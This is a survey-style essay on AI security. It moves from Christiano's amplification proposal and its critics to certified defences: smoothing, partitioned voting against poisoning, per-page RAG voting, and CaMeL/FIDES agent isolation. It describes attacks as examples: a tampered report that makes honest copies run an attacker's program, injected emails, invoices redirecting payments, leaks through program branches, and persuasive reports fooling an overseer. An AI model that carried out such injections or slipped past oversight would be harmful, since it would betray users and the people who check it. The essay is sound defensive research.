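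In the discussion under *Prize for probable problems*, Dai added that the scheme seemed able to be either safe or as capable as the best AI, depending on how finely it split tasks, but not both. Christiano answered that he was trying to match particular training techniques, not everything that an AI could gain by copying people. He saw people as a useful source of data that may also be harmful to learn from, and thought developers have to deal with each such source separately. He granted that his own definition of alignment would count this as an alignment problem, but thought it fair to set it aside. Doing so makes his task more manageable, but it also leaves out the step that was supposed to restore the group's knowledge of French and its common sense.

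Saunders's *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) describes the choice as one between high-bandwidth and low-bandwidth oversight. A high-bandwidth overseer reads large inputs and can use all of a person's skill, but an attack in the input reaches that person directly. A low-bandwidth overseer is much harder to attack but loses the skills that need the whole input. Smaller pieces therefore support the premise that base questions are safe but weaken the premise that the group can do the job. This fits Yudkowsky's complaint, in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018), that Christiano's answers to one difficulty seemed to make others worse.

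### A small core of reasoning

The argument can succeed only if pieces of some size meet both requirements. Christiano describes the questions below the base level as a core for reasoning. People could in principle write down an answer to each one, and a computer could then solve harder problems by repeatedly looking up answers. A billion answers of 100 characters each would take up about 100 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. If the core is universal, enough lookups can produce arbitrarily intelligent behaviour.

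A weak form of universality is easy to get. By trying every possible string of text, the copies could answer any question whose answer they can check. This would be impossibly slow, but distillation might gradually speed it up, much as game-playing programs learn to look at only the best moves. Christiano said in the prize discussion that the hard part is doing such a search without introducing optimization that works against the user. Some strings would fool the copies that do the checking, and a search for answers they approve of may find those strings first.

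So the core has to be small enough for people to check and rich enough to solve hard problems without a blind search. Christiano said the core didn't have to start out good at understanding users or spotting ambiguous requests, as long as it got better at both when amplified and never turned against the user. He guessed that if amplification works well, there is about a 50% chance it will use an explicit core that people understand, and a 50% chance it will use a messy one learned from people.

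Dai wondered why an explicit core would need people. If developers can give the overseers exact instructions for handling tiny pieces, they could presumably write them as a computer program. Christiano agreed that this might happen but didn't see it as an objection, since amplification and distillation could turn a safe but impractically slow program into a fast one. He also thought that a person who sees only a little text can still respond more flexibly than any program written by hand. But he had no core to propose, and finding one seems to require a much better understanding of intelligence.

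### Running the attacker's program

Langlois's main objection is that a group might run a malicious input as a program even if every base question is safe. The argument starts from the Turing machine, a simple imaginary computer that can run any program by reading and writing symbols on a long tape according to a list of rules. Meta-execution can imitate one by keeping the tape behind one pointer and the current position behind another. Copies would then answer questions such as "What symbol is at [position] on [tape]?" and "According to [rules], what should replace [symbol]?"

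A particular group won't necessarily run whatever program an attacker sends, but Langlois suspected that a useful one probably would, because systems gain this ability very easily. A computer can run any program using only `mov`, an instruction that copies data. Langlois argued that even people come close, since some instructions would probably lead a person to carry out almost any calculation as well as they could.

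Suppose a user asks the group to summarize a report that an attacker has tampered with. In an appendix, the attacker has written that the main finding depends on a calculation, and has given a long list of simple rules for carrying it out. The copies follow the rules to find out what the report concludes. Each copy compares two symbols or looks up a rule, and nothing it reads is dangerous. The calculation produces text the attacker chose, and the copies pass it upwards behind a pointer as the summary.

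No copy has misbehaved, so measuring the complexity of what each copy reads can't reveal the attack. More rounds of amplification might not help either, because the same report could work on later agents if they can still follow written rules. The attack would then be no harder for an attacker to find. The limit on the group's total work doesn't prevent this, because the billion operations in Christiano's example are enough to run a substantial program.

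Running an attacker's program is harmless if the group treats the result as part of the report and not as its own answer. To do this, the group could record where each message came from and have another copy decide what to do with it. But that copy would have to recognize that something was wrong, and Saunders pointed out that this is harder when each copy sees only a little. Developers may have to accept that the group can run any program, and hope that malicious inputs are hard to find or seldom work. In that case, limiting what each copy sees makes the copies more secure but may make the whole system less secure.

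### The prize and the silence that followed

Christiano had offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. He especially wanted criticisms that showed why the natural ways to fix a problem would fail. He gave $5,000 to Dai for pointing out how hard it is to learn corrigibility in small pieces, $3,000 to Langlois for the argument about running arbitrary programs, and $2,000 to Saunders for explaining the choice between kinds of oversight.

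The awards didn't mean Christiano thought the approach had failed. When he announced the contest, he had already listed the danger that some important parts of human thinking might be too big to learn safely but impossible to split safely. Dai's objection develops that worry in detail. Christiano called Langlois's argument an "intuition pump" for thinking that security amplification is harder than it looks. That description is fair, because the argument gives a strong reason to expect trouble but doesn't prove that every useful group can be hijacked. He credited Saunders more for a clear explanation than for a new observation.

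A reader later found almost no mention of security amplification on LessWrong and asked whether people no longer thought it important, had run out of ideas, or were too few to work on everything. Someone replied that the approach sounded like building a bureaucracy out of well-behaved agents, and that such a bureaucracy wouldn't necessarily behave well.

The researcher John Wentworth has suggested that large organizations work so badly because people find it very hard to discover new ways of dividing a problem neatly into parts. He thinks anyone who could do it reliably would make a great deal of money. If he is right, the group may be unable to split hard questions well, even when nobody is attacking it. Bureaucracies are only loosely comparable, since their members have careers and rivalries that copies of one honest agent would lack. But another commenter on the forums argued that most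 people in real bureaucracies also mean well.

Another comment objected to a plan to link many simulated researchers, each working for three months, on the grounds that they couldn't pass enough information to one another. Having each researcher imitate a single logic gate would get around this, because enough gates can compute anything, but the commenter replied that combining safe parts doesn't in general produce a safe whole.

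## Defences with proofs: voting over altered or partial inputs

Nobody has proved that meta-execution makes attacks harder to find, but there are proofs for several narrower defences that also work by controlling what each call sees. Each proof assumes a limit on what the attacker can change.

### Voting over noisy copies

In randomized smoothing, a classifier labels many copies of a picture, each with different random noise added, and the most common label wins. The attacker chooses the picture but can't choose the noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a limit on how far an attacker can shift the vote.

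The size of an alteration is measured as a distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in colour values, scaled to run from 0 to 1. An alteration with a distance of 1 could change one pixel by the full range of 255 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, so the noisy copies form a cloud around the picture. With only two possible labels, the proof goes like this:

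1. Suppose the classifier gives the right label to a share p of the cloud, where p is more than one half.
2. The attacker moves the picture by a distance r, and the whole cloud moves with it. If r is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so most of the votes can't change.
3. In the worst case, all the classifier's errors lie on the side the attacker is moving towards, beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the move. This boundary is Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the original picture, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p.
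4. The move brings the picture r/σ standard deviations closer to the boundary. The right label still wins if r is less than

σΦ⁻¹(p).

If σ is 0.5 and p is 90%, then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, and no alteration smaller than 0.64 can change the result. An alteration of 0.5 could cut the right label's share of the vote to 61%, but no lower. This limit of 0.64 rises to 1.16 if p is 99% and falls to 0.13 if p is 60%.

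The proof assumes nothing about how the classifier works, so it holds against attacks nobody has thought of yet. Tailored attacks broke many of the image ensembles that had no such proof.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that the system labels correctly and provably keeps labelling correctly under any alteration up to the stated distance:

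| Distance | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows guarantees at larger distances, but it also hides more of the picture.

These distances are small. The tests of image ensembles usually let an attacker change every colour value by up to 8 steps, which allows a distance of about 12 on a 224-by-224-pixel image. A distance of 0.5, spread evenly, changes each value by about a third of a step.

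The guarantee also takes a lot of computation, because the system has to estimate p by counting votes. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 calls and 110 seconds to certify each picture, and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. Labelling a picture without certifying it took 100 calls and 0.15 seconds, but with so few votes the system abstained on 12% of pictures. An attacker who can't change the winning label may still force the system to abstain by bringing the vote close to a tie.

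Later researchers improved accuracy by using diffusion models to remove the noise before classifying the picture. But this still takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs per picture, according to *LipNeXt* (2026), which also argues that even a 0.1% rate of false certificates is too high for security-critical uses. *LipNeXt* instead builds networks whose output provably can't change too sharply, which gives a guarantee without sampling.

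### Noise in text

Adding a little noise to every value makes sense for a picture but not for a sentence. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) therefore removes random parts of the user's query and leaves the developer's instructions intact. SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the results. Its proof assumes that an attack stops working once at least k of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) assumes only that the attack usually stops working at that point.

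Either assumption is plausible for the near-gibberish strings that some automated attacks produce, but an argument in ordinary English is still persuasive with a few typos in it. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* treats psychological manipulation over several turns of conversation as a distinct threat, and cites evidence that it raises attackers' success rates by up to 32 percentage points.

More fundamentally, smoothing doesn't cover persuasion because it guarantees only that the system will treat a slightly altered input like the original. A persuasive argument for sabotage usually isn't a slightly altered version of something harmless, so the vote has no safe original answer to preserve.

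### Giving each call one part

Sometimes an attacker completely controls a few items instead of slightly controlling all of them. The defender can then divide the items among many calls, so that each bad item reaches only one call.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses this approach against poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data. It divides the training examples into k parts, trains a separate classifier on each, and has the classifiers vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part using only the example's own contents, so adding one example can't move the others to a different part.

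Adding or deleting an example therefore affects one classifier and changes at most one vote. If that vote moves from the leading label to the runner-up, the gap between them shrinks by two. Suppose 30 of 50 classifiers answer "dog" and 11 answer "cat". Nine poisoned examples could change the count to 21 against 20, and "dog" would still win, but a tenth could reverse the result. Altering an example counts as two changes, because it amounts to deleting one and adding another.

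The argument starts from the votes the classifiers actually cast, so it doesn't require their errors to be independent. It also holds regardless of what the poisoned examples contain.

In the results below, the last column gives the number of additions or deletions at which half of the test pictures still have a correct, certified label:

| Training pictures | Parts | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
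|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

Splitting the training data into more parts allows a wider gap in the vote but leaves less data for each classifier. Splitting works well for handwritten digits, which are easy to learn from a few examples, but badly for photographs. Nine photographs are less than 0.02% of the CIFAR-10 training set, so an attacker wouldn't need many more to exceed the guaranteed limit.

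The method does much better if the attacker can change only the labels, because every classifier can then safely learn from all the training images without their labels. With 1,000 parts, Levine and Feizi reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the predictions for half of the test images withstood 392 false labels.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantees of an earlier method by using each example to train several classifiers. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) shows that, if its conjecture is true, both methods come within a constant factor of the best possible defence when they use the most data-efficient learner. Much larger gains may therefore require learners that need less data.

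### One web page per call

Dividing the input also works when a language model answers questions using documents from a search (retrieval-augmented generation). When a model reads ten web pages together, a single malicious page can corrupt its answer. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) have the model answer once from each page and then combine the answers.

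For multiple-choice questions, the defence takes a vote among calls that each read one page. Suppose one of ten pages is malicious, and the calls that read the other nine favour answer A over answer B by six to three. The malicious page can add only one vote for B, so A wins whatever that page contains.

Written answers are harder to count, since "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" give the same answer in different words. Xiang and colleagues therefore count how many answers contain each keyword and discard the rare ones. A final call receives only the question and the surviving keywords. If a keyword must appear in at least two answers, one malicious page can't introduce "Fuji" unless a benign page also led to it. The malicious page can still push a keyword found in only one benign page's answer over the threshold, so the proof checks every set of keywords that could survive.

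With one malicious page in ten, Mistral-7B, a small language model, had these results on sets of 100 questions:

| Type of question | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (RealtimeQA) | 81% | 71% |
| Short answer (RealtimeQA) | 71% | 38% |
| Short answer (Natural Questions) | 61% | 26% |

On the short-answer RealtimeQA questions, the same model scored 69% when it read all the pages together, so the defence didn't reduce accuracy without an attack. A prompt injection, text that tries to give the model new instructions, cut the undefended model's accuracy to 5%, while the defended system stayed at 72%. Its certified accuracy is lower, at 38%, because it allows for the worst page anyone could write.

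The guarantee no longer holds when five of the ten pages are malicious. It also depends on enough honest pages containing the answer. Some questions require combining facts from several pages, so no call can answer them from one page. Xiang and colleagues leave these questions for future work. Ought's judges had a similar problem when the evidence against a claim was scattered through a film review.

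*PRA-RAG* (2026) gives each call more context by drawing random groups of three from eight retrieved texts. If one text is malicious, 62.5% of the possible groups exclude it. If two are malicious, only 36% exclude both.

These methods protect against a persuasive argument on one page, because the proof assumes a limit only on how many pages are bad, not on what they contain. They don't help when the argument is in the user's own question, since every call reads that, or when the same false argument appears on most of the pages. If the task is to judge a long argument, a vote among calls that each read one part would make little sense, because the parts don't each provide separate evidence about the same answer.

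### Planning without reading untrusted text

AI agents that read email and browse the web can do more damage than a model that only answers questions. An email might contain an instruction to forward the user's private messages, and the agent might obey it. In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed that one model should plan and act without reading untrusted text, while a second, quarantined model reads the text but cannot act. Debenedetti and colleagues built on this idea in 2025 with a system called CaMeL. According to *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), CaMeL's planner turns the user's request into a program before anything untrusted arrives, and the quarantined model supplies values while the program runs.

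Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present a related system called FIDES. If a user asks it to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague, it can work as follows:

1. The planner requests the emails. Software stores their text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarize that variable, and the software stores the summary in another one.
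3. The planner tells the software to send the second variable to the colleague.

The planner never reads the emails, so nothing in them can make it choose a different action. The software also labels every value as trusted or untrusted and as public or confidential, and a summary of an untrusted email is labelled untrusted too. The software blocks actions that break its rules.

Costa and colleagues took the idea of variables from Willison rather than Christiano, so the comparison with meta-execution isn't theirs. But the variables work much like Christiano's pointers, which let a copy pass on a message without opening it. The labels could also help against Langlois's attack, in which a tampered report gets honest copies to pass on the attacker's text as their own summary. The summary would still be labelled untrusted however many calls had handled it, and ordinary software would enforce the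 restrictions. The main difference from meta-execution is that the quarantined model may read a whole email at once. An attacker can therefore take control of that model, so safety depends on limiting what it can do.

### What the separation leaves open

A fixed plan stops an attacker from adding actions, but it doesn't make the content correct. An email could make the quarantined model write an empty summary. Girrens and Wang give the example of an invoice that lists the attacker's bank account. The user wanted to pay the invoice, but the money goes to the attacker. A stricter rule could block any payment whose details come from an untrusted document, but it would also block legitimate invoices.

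Costa and colleagues measured this cost on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and chat applications, with attacks planted in the data. The planner was GPT-4o:

| System | Office tasks solved | Travel | Banking | Chat | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with rules | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% | 0 |
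| FIDES without rules | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% | 21 |
| FIDES with rules | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% | 0 |

FIDES lets its planner open variables when it needs to, which is why some attacks succeeded without the rules. Costa and colleagues excluded from the zeros cases that the benchmark counted as successes but they judged harmless or misclassified. They also labelled data as untrusted wherever the benchmark included an attack on it, and a real developer wouldn't have such a list.

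Better models reduce the loss. With OpenAI's o1 as the planner, FIDES solved 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. But many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules are meant to prevent.

FIDES can handle some of these tasks by asking the quarantined model a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email requests a meeting. The planner sees only the answer, so an attacker can influence one choice but can't give the planner new instructions.

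More recent systems also fail at many tasks. Girrens and Wang's SPA stopped every attack they tried on AgentDojo, but turning on its label checks reduced the share of tasks solved from 53% to 29%. *CapLite* (2026), designed for small models, solved 25.6% of tasks. Removing the component that keeps outside text from deciding sensitive details raised this by 5.6 percentage points but let 106 of 7,432 attacks succeed.

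Planning in advance is harder still for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes a program with branches for everything it might encounter, such as a cookie notice. The programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with four on AgentDojo. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve without this protection, the protected system solved 31 on its first attempt and 62 within five. An attacker who controls part of the screen still can't add an action, but can sometimes trick the system into taking the wrong branch.

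Secrets can also leak through a program's branches. Suppose a program sets a public note to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if a confidential file mentions a merger. If the file doesn't mention one, the change never runs and the note keeps its public label, but anyone who knows the program and reads "no" learns that the file doesn't mention a merger. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes this kind of gap in CaMeL, and Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES doesn't prevent such indirect leaks. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses a system that permits only planned actions, and finds that private data can still escape in the text the quarantined model writes.

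All these designs assume that the user's request is trustworthy and that the task keeps outside data separate from instructions. Judging an argument breaks that separation, because the right action depends on what the argument says. Suppose an overseer uses such a system to decide whether to approve another AI's report. The quarantined model reads the report and answers only yes or no. This prevents the report from causing any other action, but a report that persuades the model to answer yes can still be approved. The software could refuse to act on a yes that depends on untrusted data, but then someone else would have to read the report and decide.
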